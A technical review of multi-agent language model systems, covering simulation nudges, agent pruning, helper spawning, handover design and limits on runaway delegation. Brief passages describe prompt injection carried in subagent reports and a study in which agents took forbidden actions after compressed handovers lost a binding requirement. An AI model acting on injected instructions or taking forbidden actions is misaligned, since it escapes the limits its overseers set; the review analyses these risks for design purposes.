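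### AgentDynEx: correcting the run and keeping the agents

In small simulations, the main problem is often that the agents never reach the situation the researcher wants to study. In *AgentDynEx*, Ma, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) ran four social scenarios seven times each, with three to seven agents. Only six of the 28 runs finished properly within 25 minutes. In one scenario, a professor never announced the homework, so the students kept waiting. In another, friends who were supposed to plan a surprise party got distracted by a bird and talked about it until time ran out.

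DyLAN and some later systems, which are built to complete tasks, remove the agents that contribute least. In a simulation of people this would be a mistake, because the researcher may want to study the student who never hands in homework. AgentDynEx keeps all the agents and changes what happens around them.

Before a run, the user defines milestones, which are situations the simulation should pass through, such as the first and second homework deadlines. The user also defines failure conditions, such as students trying to submit work through a website that doesn't exist. During the run, a separate language model reads the logs every 60 seconds and compares them with both lists. If the run has stalled or gone wrong, the model intervenes with a "nudge", either moving an agent to another location or making an agent say something, whichever is the smaller intervention.

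The system carries out a nudge by writing the movement or remark into the simulation's record of events. Other agents in the same place notice it like any other event and decide how to react. If the professor reminds the class to submit homework verbally, each student can still ignore the reminder. A human operator can also issue nudges. After the run, the system can suggest changes to the setup for the next attempt, a step Ma and colleagues call holistic reflection.

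They tested seven new scenarios, each with five milestones, under six conditions, for a total of 42 runs. They also counted how many completed milestones included a "notable dynamic", meaning plausible behaviour that was not in the instructions, such as cheating.

| Average milestones completed, out of 5 (completed milestones with a notable dynamic) | No nudges | Automatic nudges | Human nudges |
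|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.71 (3 of 5) | 2.43 (11 of 17) | 3.00 (14 of 21) |
| Setup revised after a first run | 1.14 (5 of 8) | 2.71 (13 of 19) | 4.86 (22 of 34) |

Automatic nudges clearly helped the simulations progress with either setup. Human operators did best when the setup was already good, because they noticed slow drift and could follow the order the agents chose. For example, when a group of simulated friends wanted to settle the budget for a trip before the destination, the automatic system kept pushing them back to the destination, while the human operator let them finish the budget first.

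The evidence that nudges do not reduce spontaneous behaviour is weaker. In each condition, between 60% and 68% of milestones had a notable dynamic, and the differences were not significant. But the runs without nudges completed only 13 milestones in total, too few to detect a moderate loss of spontaneity. Three of the paper's authors did the scoring, and each scenario ran only once per condition.

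In another study, five graduate students with teaching experience recreated classroom conflicts they had experienced. Of the 17 automatic nudges, 12 got the simulation moving again and five were redundant. Four participants found the second version of their simulation more realistic than the first. The fifth found it less realistic because the system had invented details, such as the wrong course, and the second version built on them.

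### Whether a nudged run is still evidence about people

Whether a nudge spoils a result depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Nudges change what an agent observes and leave its response open, which is why Ma and colleagues defend them. But psychologists also run experiments by changing what people observe, so a nudge can act as an experimental treatment.

In a simulation of how students respond to a penalty for late homework, the professor might forget to announce the homework. A nudge that makes the professor announce it only restores the conditions the researcher intended, so the students' later excuses and delays still provide evidence of how these agents respond to the penalty. The run can no longer show how often professors forget, but the researcher isn't studying that. A nudge that reminds students of the deadline, however, directly affects how many submit on time, which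 is part of the response being studied.

Nudges can distort comparisons even if each one is mild, because the agents' behavior triggers them. Suppose that without nudges, eight of ten students submit on time under a strict policy and four of ten under a lenient one. If low submission counts as a failure, the lenient runs will trigger more reminders, which might raise on-time submissions from four to seven. The policy's apparent effect would then shrink from four students to one.

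Leaving the runs alone doesn't avoid the problem, because if a researcher discards the 22 of 28 runs that failed and studies the other six, the conclusions apply only to groups that happened to cooperate. It is also unclear which failures are errors. Ma and colleagues count it as a failure when students keep considering whom to take to the prom and never decide, or when friends keep planning a party without holding it. An agent that forgets a promise it has just made probably does so because of a weakness in the software. But real people do put off decisions, so a nudge that ends the delay may remove a genuine finding.

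Researchers can limit the damage by listing in advance the outcomes that nudges must not affect, and by recording every nudge with its time and reason. They can also measure a nudge's effect directly by forking every agent and the state of the simulated world just before it, applying the nudge in only one copy, and comparing the outcomes over many repetitions. With three to seven agents, this requires a manageable amount of computation.

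Even a run that needed no nudges shows only how language models behave when they play people. Zheng and colleagues make the same reservation about their ten million agents, since the audits compare the shared answers with the model's own answers and so would preserve any bias in them. Ma and colleagues advise treating simulation outputs as hypotheses about human behaviour. In one of their classroom cases, a student secretly used AI for a group project, lied when a teammate asked about it, and later admitted it. A teacher could reasonably watch for that sequence in a real class, but the simulation doesn't show how often it happens.

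## DyLAN and later systems: removing the agents that contribute least

AgentDynEx keeps all its simulated people, but a team of agents that exists only to answer a question can remove a member that adds nothing. Such a member uses tokens in every round, and its mistakes can mislead the others. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DyLAN, an early system that removes language model agents during a run.

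### Ranking agents during a run

DyLAN gives the same question to several agents, which answer separately in the first round. In each later round, they read the previous round's answers and write new ones. Partway through, another language model, the ranker, picks the best two current answers, and only the agents that wrote them continue. On exam questions, this selection happened in the third round on average, out of a maximum of four.

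The run ends early if more than two thirds of the agents in a round give the same answer. Liu and colleagues took this threshold from Byzantine fault tolerance, the theory of how computers can agree when some of them fail or send false messages. In that theory, a group needs at least 3p + 1 machines to tolerate p faulty ones. DyLAN's usual team of four can therefore stop even if one agent disagrees.

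In tests with GPT-3.5, the ranker improved accuracy modestly. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and from 33.8% to 35.7% on a set of mathematics problems. The stopping rule mainly reduced computation. Without it, the average number of model calls per MMLU question rose from 4.39 to 13, while accuracy barely changed.

### Scoring agents before the main run

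DyLAN can also choose a smaller team in advance. All the candidates take part in a trial, after which an algorithm gives each one an "agent importance score". During the trial, each agent rates the previous round's answers from 1 to 5. The algorithm divides an agent's ratings by their total, so that they add up to 1, and then works backwards from the last round:

I_{t−1,i} = Σ_j I_{t,j} × w_{t−1,i,j}

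Here I_{t,j} is agent j's credit in round t, and w_{t−1,i,j} is the share of j's rating that goes to agent i's earlier answer. On reasoning questions, the agents that agree in the last round start with equal credit and the others start with none. An agent's importance score is the sum of its credit over all rounds.

Suppose agents W, X, Y and Z are working out a price. In round 1, W and X answer 100, while Y and Z answer 96. In round 2, Y switches to 100, so three of the four agree and the trial stops. W, X and Y each start with a third of the credit. W rates the first-round answers of W, X, Y and Z at 5, 3, 1 and 1. X rates them at 4, 4, 1 and 1, and Y at 3, 3, 2 and 2. Each agent's ratings add up to 10, so W's first answer receives shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and W's credit for round 1 is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4.

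| Agent | Answers | Credit in round 2 | Credit in round 1 | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100, 100 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| X | 100, 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Y | 96, 100 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Z | 96, 96 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The ratings Z gives have no effect because Z has no credit to pass on. If the main run has room for three agents, Z is left out.

Choosing the team this way helped more than the ranker did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, cutting the team from 12 agents to 8 raised the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 82.9%, while a random choice of 8 gave 75.6%. On five MMLU subjects, cutting the team from 7 agents to 4 raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.6%, while a random choice of 4 gave 64.8%. DyLAN chose its teams using trials on all the test questions, but without the correct answers. Using trials on a tenth of the questions gave almost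 the same scores, 82.3% on HumanEval and 72.2% on MMLU.

Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with Shapley values, which measure how much accuracy changes when an agent joins various teams. When at least one agent had relevant expertise, the scores matched these values better than giving every agent equal credit did. Equal credit was slightly closer when no agent had relevant expertise.

### Removing links or skipping rounds

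Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) obtained a less favourable result for DyLAN in *Cut the Crap*. With five GPT-4 agents, it scored 80.2% on MMLU, while a single agent scored 82.1%. Their own system, AgentPrune, keeps all the agents but removes links between them. It gives each link a weight, tries different sets of links and raises the weights of those that lead to good answers. It then deletes the links with the lowest weights in one step and leaves the rest unchanged. It can do this in the early rounds of a long run. For simpler tasks, it learns from five or ten questions and uses the same links for the remaining questions.

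Many messages were unnecessary. Randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the links in teams of four GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy by up to 2.83%. Adding AgentPrune to GPTSwarm, another multi-agent system, reduced the cost of the MMLU test from $47.60 to $23.05 and accuracy from 84.0% to 83.1%. Cutting off an agent that disagrees is the right response if someone has tampered with it. When instructions were sabotaged, a fully connected team scored 83.9% with pruning and 78.4% without it.

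*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes both agents and links, separately for each round. The system learns link weights from 40 sample questions and drops the most weakly connected agents from each round. It then learns new weights and drops the weakest links. An agent may be absent from one round and take part in the next, but the system fixes this schedule before testing begins.

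With the small model Llama 3 8B, AgentDropout raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.7% to 68.7% and cut prompt tokens by about 30%. When the researchers removed agents at random but still learned which links to drop, the average was 66.7%, so the choice of agents mattered. With the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, the full method gained only one point. AgentDropout and AgentPrune remain standard comparisons. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) tests a version of AgentPrune that uses development data to choose which sixth of the links to keep and never revises that choice.

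### Training an orchestrator to stop calling weak agents

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a trained orchestrator decides at each step which agent acts next. The agents differ in their models, tools and ways of reasoning, such as criticising or summarising. The orchestrator stops choosing agents that add little but doesn't delete them, so it can choose them again when the state of the task changes. Training changes how it chooses agents only after a task is completed.

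The reward used by Dang and colleagues combines the quality of the result, r, with a penalty for computation, C_t. At the last step T it is R_T = r − λC_T, and at earlier steps it is R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t, where the penalty weight λ is set to 0.1 and the discount γ to 0.99. For questions with a known answer, r is 1 if the team is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for a step is C_t = F × log(1 + t/φ), where F measures the computation or tokens used and φ is the maximum number of steps, so the same amount of computation is penalized more at later steps.

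With F fixed at 1 and a maximum of four steps, a correct answer after two steps earns about 0.93, and one after four steps earns 0.79. If stopping after two steps gives a 70% chance of being right, two more steps are worth taking only if they raise that chance above about 84%.

With large models, training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.689 to 0.773. With small models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and two of the four scores fell. Token use declined in almost all settings, but the number of active agents declined only with the large models. With small models, the orchestrator reduced token use mainly by choosing agents that used fewer tokens.

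| Method | What it removes | When | Can the agent or link return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyLAN's ranker | Agents | During a run | Not in the same run |
| DyLAN's importance score | Agents | Between a trial and the main run | Only after a new trial |
| AgentPrune | Links | Early in a run, or before it | No |
| AgentDropout | Agents from particular rounds, then links | Before a run | An agent can, in rounds where the schedule includes it |
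| Evolving orchestrator | An agent's turns | During a run, with learning between runs | Yes, at any step |

### Losing the agent that is right

Suppose W, X, Y and Z were asked what a $100 item costs after a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise. The cut brings the price to $80 and the rise adds $16, so the answer is $96. Only Z gave this answer at the end. Y had it earlier but abandoned it. Y still scores more than three times as much as Z, because the importance calculation never uses the correct answer.

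The outcome is worse if W, X and Y all answer 100 from the start. Three out of four is more than two thirds, so DyLAN stops after the first round and no other agent sees Z's reasoning. The average of 4.39 calls with a team of four suggests that many runs ended after the first round. Without the stopping rule, a ranker that treats agreement as a sign of quality would keep two of the three wrong agents and remove Z. A careful ranker might check the arithmetic, but it is also a language model and can make the same mistake.

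The evolving orchestrator is less exposed to this problem during training, because its reward depends on the correct answer when a task has one. It can learn that an agent that often disagrees with the others is usually right. However, it combines the results of parallel attempts by majority vote, so a single correct attempt can still be outvoted.

A dissenting agent is right often enough to affect accuracy. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, put 1,754 questions to three agents from different companies. After debate the agents split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of those splits, about a quarter. Majority voting scored 74.3%, while picking the right answer whenever any agent had it would have scored 84.3%. Always siding with the dissenter would still be a poor rule, because the minority was wrong in most splits. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*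 (2025) finds that debates rarely overturn a wrong majority, but that these reversals contribute the most to final accuracy.

Discussion can also hide dissent before a ranker scores the agents. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from seven providers judged 600 pieces of code, first separately and then in debate. A single round of debate erased the disagreement that later checks need. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of agents that adopted the wrong answer of a unanimous majority. Some still represented the fact behind their original answer, but a ranker that reads only the stated answers would count them as agreeing.

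### Shared errors and the two-thirds rule

In fault-tolerant computing, a group of four machines can cope with one fault of any kind, including deliberately false messages, but this guarantee fails if three machines fail together. Engineers can rely on it when machines fail for separate reasons, because several are then unlikely to fail at once. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that language models from the same family can fail identically because of a shared bias in their training data or a weakness in a shared prompt.

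Suppose each of four agents is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong on the same question is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or about 2.7%. They trigger the stopping rule only if they also choose the same wrong answer. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, all four give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions. Real copies fall between these cases, since random sampling and different role instructions vary their answers a little.

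*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of independent answers, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Four agents with a correlation of 0.5 give the equivalent of only 1.6 independent answers. At that correlation, the effective number stays below two however many agents are added.

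Different models often make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Meta models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

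Even the guarantee of tolerating one fault may not carry over. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single disruptive agent was enough to make groups of agents fail at the simple task of agreeing on a number. The groups usually failed by never reaching agreement, rather than by agreeing on a corrupted value.

### Keeping dissenters and letting agents return

Nguyen and colleagues keep every agent and filter the messages instead. In each round, another language model selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the system passes these on unchanged. In the pricing example, W, X and Y would each read Z's answer of 96 without the repeated 100s.

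This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 2.1 to 9.7 points over ordinary debate, and by 1.1 to 5.9 points over a simple majority vote. The method also shows agents the previous vote and a confidence estimate for each answer, so the filter does not account for the whole gain. All four models in the comparison had at most 8 billion parameters.

In AgentRevive, described in *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent is active, on standby or terminated at any point in the run. An agent on standby writes nothing new, but a summary of its last answer still circulates. It can become active again, whereas a terminated agent cannot. Liu and colleagues suspected that DyLAN's ranker helps by filtering out agents that have made a temporary mistake. If so, permanent removal excludes an agent from the rest of the run because of a temporary mistake.

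AgentRevive reports average performance 2.33% better than strong alternatives, with 15% fewer tokens. But to guard against made-up facts, its training penalises active agents whose messages differ from the group's average. Z's message would differ most, so the penalty works against Z unless the reward for correct answers outweighs it.

HiVA (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add or delete agents between iterations, based on feedback from the task. TacoMAS also removes agents and creates new roles. HiVA chooses among its existing agents partly at random, favouring those that have done well, so an agent with a poor record still gets occasional turns and can improve it. SERO, the system in *Roles with Rails* (2026), will not delete a validator, or the last agent with a capability the task needs, on the basis of a noisy contribution score. This rule would protect a team's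 only mathematician, but not one of four agents that can all do arithmetic.

He and colleagues tried to determine when a minority's answer should replace the majority's. A language model that read the whole debate did more harm than good, since only 42.7% of its reversals of the majority were corrections. They then trained a conventional classifier on 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it brought new arguments. Of this classifier's reversals, 81.2% were corrections. Eight of the features rely on GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, so the classifier still depends partly on a language model. The researchers also tuned its threshold separately for each dataset to get the largest net gain, so it may do worse on unfamiliar questions. The classifier needs the dissenter's answer and the record of the debate, so a system that prunes agents would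 have to run it before removing any of them.

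## AgentSpawn: creating a helper during a task and merging its work back

DyLAN and its successors begin with a full team and drop or silence the weaker members. *AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) instead proposes starting a programming task with one agent, which creates helpers only if the code turns out to be harder to change than it looked. Costa reports benchmark results but lists building the prototype as future work, so AgentSpawn is mainly of interest as a design.

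### Deciding when to create a helper

While the agent works, the system tracks five measures. It rescales each one linearly to run from 0 to 1, then calculates their weighted sum, called the spawn score. If the score exceeds 0.7, the agent creates a child. The measure with the highest rescaled value determines the child's specialty.

| Measure | Weight | Specialist if this measure is highest | Example value | Contribution |
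|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that must change together | 0.30 | Refactoring | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.20 | Code simplification | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Tests that fail after a change | 0.25 | Testing and debugging | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Share of the context window in use | 0.15 | Context compression | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Uncertainty about the next action | 0.10 | Research and analysis | 0.4 | 0.040 |
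| Spawn score | | | | 0.715 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. In this example, the score is just high enough for the agent to create a refactoring specialist. If the test measure had been 0.7 instead of 0.8, the score would have been 0.69 and the agent would have continued alone.

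The two largest weights add up to 0.55, so at least three measures have to be high before the agent creates a helper. This prevents needless helpers, but a completely full context adds only 0.15 to the score, so the agent creates no helper unless the other four measures average about 0.65. A full context is one of the main reasons to use subagents, so a separate rule for it would be safer.

The rescaling is another weak point, because Costa doesn't specify where the lowest and highest values come from. A change to nine files scores 0.89 if the range is 1 to 10 files, but 0.08 if it is 1 to 100. Kamboj's agents avoided this problem by comparing the time a task needs with the time available, both in clock cycles.

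*EffGen* (2026) describes a similar trigger with five weighted factors, but scores the request before dividing it into subtasks. AgentSpawn's score can also reflect problems that appear later, such as a small edit that breaks thirty tests.

### What the child receives

The parent's memory has three stores: past conversation turns and code events, knowledge about the codebase, and the files and variables currently in use. The system gives each item in them a relevance score:

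r = 0.3K + 0.3D + 0.2T + 0.2S

K is the fraction of the child's task keywords that appear in the item, and D measures how closely the item's files and functions are connected to the task. T measures how recent the item is, and S measures how similar it is in meaning to the task. The child receives a copy of every item that scores above 0.5, so the operation is a partial fork, despite the system's name.

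Suppose agent A is repairing a shop's checkout page and creates a child to restructure the price calculation. One of A's oldest memory items is that the payment company rejects amounts with more than two decimal places. With values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for the four terms, this item scores 0.30 and is not passed to the child. A recent test log containing the relevant file names, with values of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 0.4, scores 0.79 and is passed on. Without the payment rule, the child might write a calculation that produces three decimal places.

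The package sent to the child also contains:

- skills, which are prompt templates such as one for writing unit tests, if they resemble the child's task;
- the state of the work, including the current file, the line number and pending changes;
- the task, with its constraints and expected outcome;
- the five measures and the spawn score.

Recording the score lets a developer check later whether helpers created at a score of 0.71 were worth creating. The package has no field for tools or permissions, so the design doesn't specify which permissions a child inherits. A refactoring child needs to edit code but doesn't need A's email account, and a developer would have to add a rule to make that distinction.

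### What the child sends back

The parent resumes when the child returns a second package. It contains a status (success, failure or partial), the child's output and code changes, a record of its actions, any skills it learned, and figures such as tokens used and tests passed. The parent summarizes the key decisions in the record, adds the child's memories to its own, and applies the code changes. It can also adopt skills that worked well.

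Codex merges results, but in AgentSpawn the parent also takes over some of the child's experience. The package has no separate field for memories, so the parent has to reconstruct them from the record of actions, and its summary may leave out something important.

Without a status field, a parent agent can mistake a worker's failure for a result. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems by dividing the investigation among workers. Reporting back was voluntary, and 98 of 554 workers reported nothing, which looked the same as having found nothing. About half of all the workers had stopped exactly at their step limit, so some of those that didn't report may have run out of steps. Similarly, Anthropic says that earlier versions of Claude Code returned the text of an API error as if it were the subagent's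 findings, and sometimes reported results for a subagent that was still running.

A report can also carry instructions that the child picked up from a web page or a file. Claude Code scans each report before the parent reads it and flags text that imitates the tool's own messages or mentions settings for skipping permission checks. Anthropic warns that the scan doesn't determine whether the text is malicious and doesn't replace limits on what a subagent can access. Costa proposes validation checks before merging but doesn't describe them. Such checks would matter for skills too, since a bad skill in the parent's library could pass to later children.

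### Three ways to resolve conflicting edits

Up to four children can work at once, each from its own snapshot of the parent's memory. The system doesn't lock any files. Once the children finish, it compares their changes in pairs and looks for files that both have edited. It then resolves each conflict in one of three ways:

1. If the children changed different lines, the system combines the edits automatically. Costa puts this at 15% of conflicts.
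2. If the edits overlap, a language model reads both and tries to write a version that serves both purposes (73%).
3. If the two edits are irreconcilable, the parent decides what to do (12%).

Costa bases the 73% on an analysis of typical conflicts in refactoring tasks, but also uses it as the chance that a language model's merge succeeds. These uses are inconsistent, because if the model succeeded in 73% of the 85% of conflicts that need it, the parent would have to handle 23% of all conflicts, not 12%.

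Costa also assumes that automatic merging always works when the edits are on different lines. Suppose one child changes the shop's prices from dollars to cents near the top of a file, while another adds free shipping for orders over 50 further down. The edits merge automatically, but every order over 50 cents now ships free. If the two edits were in different files, the system wouldn't detect a conflict at all. Each child's own tests may pass, so the parent needs to run the tests again on the combined code. This matters even more with hundreds of agents, as in Cursor's coding swarms.

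### The whole context, a selection or a written brief

AgentSpawn selects what to pass on to the helper, a compromise between passing on everything and passing on only a written brief. Claude Code offers both of these simpler options, and since August 2026 it has by default let the model start forks on its own, each with the full conversation.

A full copy includes conclusions the parent has since abandoned. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, finds that this harms some smaller models. A child may act on an outdated conclusion even when the evidence it has contains the right answer. AgentSpawn's relevance score offers little protection, because a conclusion the parent corrected five minutes ago is almost as recent as the correction and uses the same keywords.

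*SearchSwarm* (2026) relies on written briefs for long research tasks. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), starting a child without the parent's context shortens the maximum context but uses more tokens in total, because the parent has to repeat relevant information for each child. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that delegation by prompt depends on how well the orchestrator describes the task, and that no formal contract catches omissions.

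When a handover loses information, it often still mentions a requirement but no longer makes clear that it is mandatory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks in which a step had to happen first, such as a security review before sharing a document. A reviewer with the full context correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 trials. A separate model call then wrote a handover, and another call chose an action from it without seeing the original policy.

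When the handover stated the obstacle directly, the last agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, the handover no longer presented the obstacle as binding in 97.2% of cases, and the agent took a forbidden action in 31.9%. When the handover left the matter for someone else to settle, the agent took a forbidden action in 60.8% of trials. In one example, the handover still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

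The researchers then repaired a set of damaged handovers by adding four things: an explicit instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of agents that recognized the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Without the instruction to stop, the other three additions raised recognition to only 40.6%. The agents followed a policy of treating the handover as authoritative, so a damaged handover may do less harm where a child agent can look up the rules itself.

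Telling the last agent to check for authorization also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, although the handovers were as damaged as before. A good final result therefore doesn't rule out a bad handover. Similarly, when Sehgal and colleagues deliberately cut off long tool results, their agent still identified the faulty process in all 15 runs, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68.

These findings suggest that AgentSpawn should copy every requirement word for word into the package's list of constraints and use relevance scores only for the rest. The child would then receive the rule about decimal places, however old that rule was.

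### When a handover is worth the loss

Whether a parent should hand work to a helper depends on how much its long context hurts its performance. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model a task as a series of steps that must all succeed. They define the loss of a step that fails with probability ε as g = −log(1 − ε), so the losses of successive steps add up. A single agent's loss per step rises as its context fills. Dividing the work gives each agent a short context but adds a fixed loss h at every handover.

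In their illustrative example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and each handover summary takes 300. The loss per step is 0.002 + 0.000005c, where c is the number of tokens in context, and the loss per handover, h, is 0.02. Over 20 transactions, a single agent's total loss is 0.56, giving a 57% chance of getting everything right. Splitting the work among four agents, with five transactions each, reduces the total loss to 0.34, including three handovers, and raises the chance to 71%. With only six transactions, a single agent does slightly better than two (92% against 91%).

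Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how quickly one agent's accuracy fell and the loss from a handover, and predicted that dividing the work would help from about ten steps. The divided system did better than the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They tested only one language model on one task, and nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the crossover point is still a prediction.

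The model also helps explain why studies of multi-agent systems disagree. If an agent handles a long context just as well as a short one, dividing the work has no benefit and adds overhead at each handover. Under this model, context load is the main reason to divide a task, but it makes up only 15% of AgentSpawn's score.

### Figures that do not fit together

The evidence for AgentSpawn is weak. Costa writes that the weights "would be learned" in a full implementation, but elsewhere describes them as tuned on initial benchmarks. Costa's future work includes implementing the prototype and testing it on SWE-bench (a set of real software issues from GitHub) and Defects4J (a set of Java bugs) "with proper baseline configurations". The paper already contains results for both, so it is unclear what those results measure.

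AgentSpawn reports its main results as percentage gains over a single GPT-4 agent, without the underlying scores. The gains are 97% on SWE-bench, 85% on Defects4J and 74% on a set of refactoring tasks. Another table gives overall completion rates of 45% for a single agent and 67% for AgentSpawn, a gain of only 49%. The two tables can't both be right if they cover the same tasks, because the overall gain would have to be between 74% and 97%.

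The cost figures are also puzzling.

| | Single agent | AgentSpawn |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 87,000 | 134,000 |
| Tasks completed | 45% | 67% |
| Tokens per completed task | 193,000 | 200,000 |
| Reported cost per completed task | $2.30 | $2.10 |

AgentSpawn uses about 3% more tokens per success, but Costa reports that it costs 9% less. Both could be true if its average token were about 12% cheaper, for instance because the child agents ran on a cheaper model or reused cached text, but Costa mentions neither.

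AgentSpawn gives the time limit for a child as ten minutes in one place and 30 in another. Costa considers spawning worthwhile for subtasks that would take a single agent more than 15 minutes, so a ten-minute limit would stop many children given such subtasks before they finished, unless they worked much faster than their parent.

A later paper, *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026), nonetheless repeats the claim that AgentSpawn improves completion rates. The paper, which gives child agents memories from months of earlier sessions, calls AgentSpawn its closest predecessor.

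Developers can still use the design as a list of what to decide before letting an agent create helpers: a trigger that someone can inspect, a rule for selecting memories, a structured package to send in each direction, and a procedure for handling conflicts. In Costa's figures, removing the adaptive trigger lowers completion on SWE-bench by 23%, while removing memory selection lowers it by only 2%, so knowing when to create a helper may matter more than choosing what it remembers. A fair test of this would give a single agent the same number of tokens and include a version that creates the same number of helpers at random moments.

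### Runaway creation and its limits

If child agents can create children of their own, the number of agents grows quickly. If each agent creates b others, down to depth d, the total created is b + b² + ... + b^d. For b = 4 and d = 5, this is 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 agents, three quarters of them in the last generation. Reducing the depth to 3 lowers the total to 84.

Costa limits the depth to three and the number of concurrent children to four per agent. If the parent counts as the first level, at most 20 helpers can exist at once (4 children and 16 grandchildren). Neither limit caps the total over a long run, because a parent can create four more children after its first four finish.

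Claude Code's limits changed several times within two months. In its release notes for June 8 to 12, Anthropic (2026) announced that subagents could create their own subagents, to a maximum depth of five. The company's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists the later changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Stated purpose or effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 8–12 | Nesting allowed, up to five levels | Prevent "runaway concurrent trees" |
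| July 17 | At most 200 subagents per session | Stop "runaway delegation loops" |
| July 21 | At most 20 running at once, and nesting off by default | Keep one message from starting an unlimited number |
| July 24 | Nesting back on, up to three levels by default | None given |
| August 7 | Limit of 200 per session removed | Long sessions no longer refuse new agents |

In late November the defaults were still three levels and 20 concurrent subagents, with no limit on the total. Users can change both numbers. The earlier limit on the total was the only cap on how many agents a session could create, but it also blocked legitimate work in long sessions.

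In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent at the maximum depth doesn't receive the tool for creating others, so it does the work itself. EffGen's agents also do the work themselves at maximum depth. If 20 subagents are already running in Claude Code, a request for another fails with an instruction not to retry. Queuing such requests could leave the system stuck, because 20 parents could fill all the places while waiting for children that couldn't start.

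OpenClaw, another agent system, allows each agent five active children by default. Because the limit applies to each agent separately, the number of agents can grow fivefold with each level. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five, which would permit 3,905 agents if no other limit applied. The system therefore also limits how many agents can run at once overall.

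Numerical limits don't prevent an agent from passing its whole task to a child, which can then pass it on again. *LCM* (2026) describes a rule against this. Before delegating, a subagent must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping, and the system rejects the request if it would keep nothing. Each level then has a smaller job than the one above, so the chain has to end. However, the rule depends on accurate descriptions and doesn't limit the number of children, since an agent that keeps one small job can still hand out twenty others.

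## TacoMAS: changing the team more slowly than its members adapt

Costa's limits on AgentSpawn control how many helpers exist at once, but not how often the team changes. A verifier might learn to check a searcher's figures against the original documents. If the system replaces the searcher in the same round, the verifier's new method may not suit the replacement's messages. *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets agents revise how they work after every round, but changes who is on the team only every few rounds.

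### A fast loop and a slow loop

TacoMAS represents the team as a graph in which a link from one agent to another means the second reads the first's messages. At round t the graph is G_t = (T_t, Φ_t), where T_t is the topology and Φ_t is the agents' capabilities, meaning their prompts, memories and tools. The team starts with a planner, a searcher, a calculator, a verifier and a reflector. One agent, called the sink, gives the final answer.

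In each round the agents work with their present links. A language model acting as judge then gives each agent a contribution score from 0 to 1, whereas DyLAN's agents rate each other. A supervising model reads the agent's work and the judge's comments, identifies errors and writes a plan for the next round, which goes into the agent's prompt. In symbols,

Φ_{t+1} = F^C(Φ_t; T_t, ξ_t),

where ξ_t is the record of the round and F^C is the fast update. It changes the capabilities and leaves the topology alone.

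Every K rounds, if the answer still scores too low, the supervising model can also change the team:

T_{t+K} = F^T(T_t; Φ_{t:t+K}, ξ_{t:t+K}).

This slow update, F^T, draws on everything that has happened since the previous one. The supervising model is instructed to consider removing agents that score below 0.2, to consider adding an agent when no agent supplies a needed piece of evidence, and to prefer new links to new agents. By default, K is 2. Each update allows at most two replacements and four link edits, the team can't exceed 20 agents, and the sink can't be removed.

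When TacoMAS spawns an agent, the supervising model writes the agent's role and goal and chooses its tools, so the new agent doesn't inherit permissions from the one it replaces. The supervising model can also write a memory note for an agent, but TacoMAS has no step that copies the departing agent's memory.

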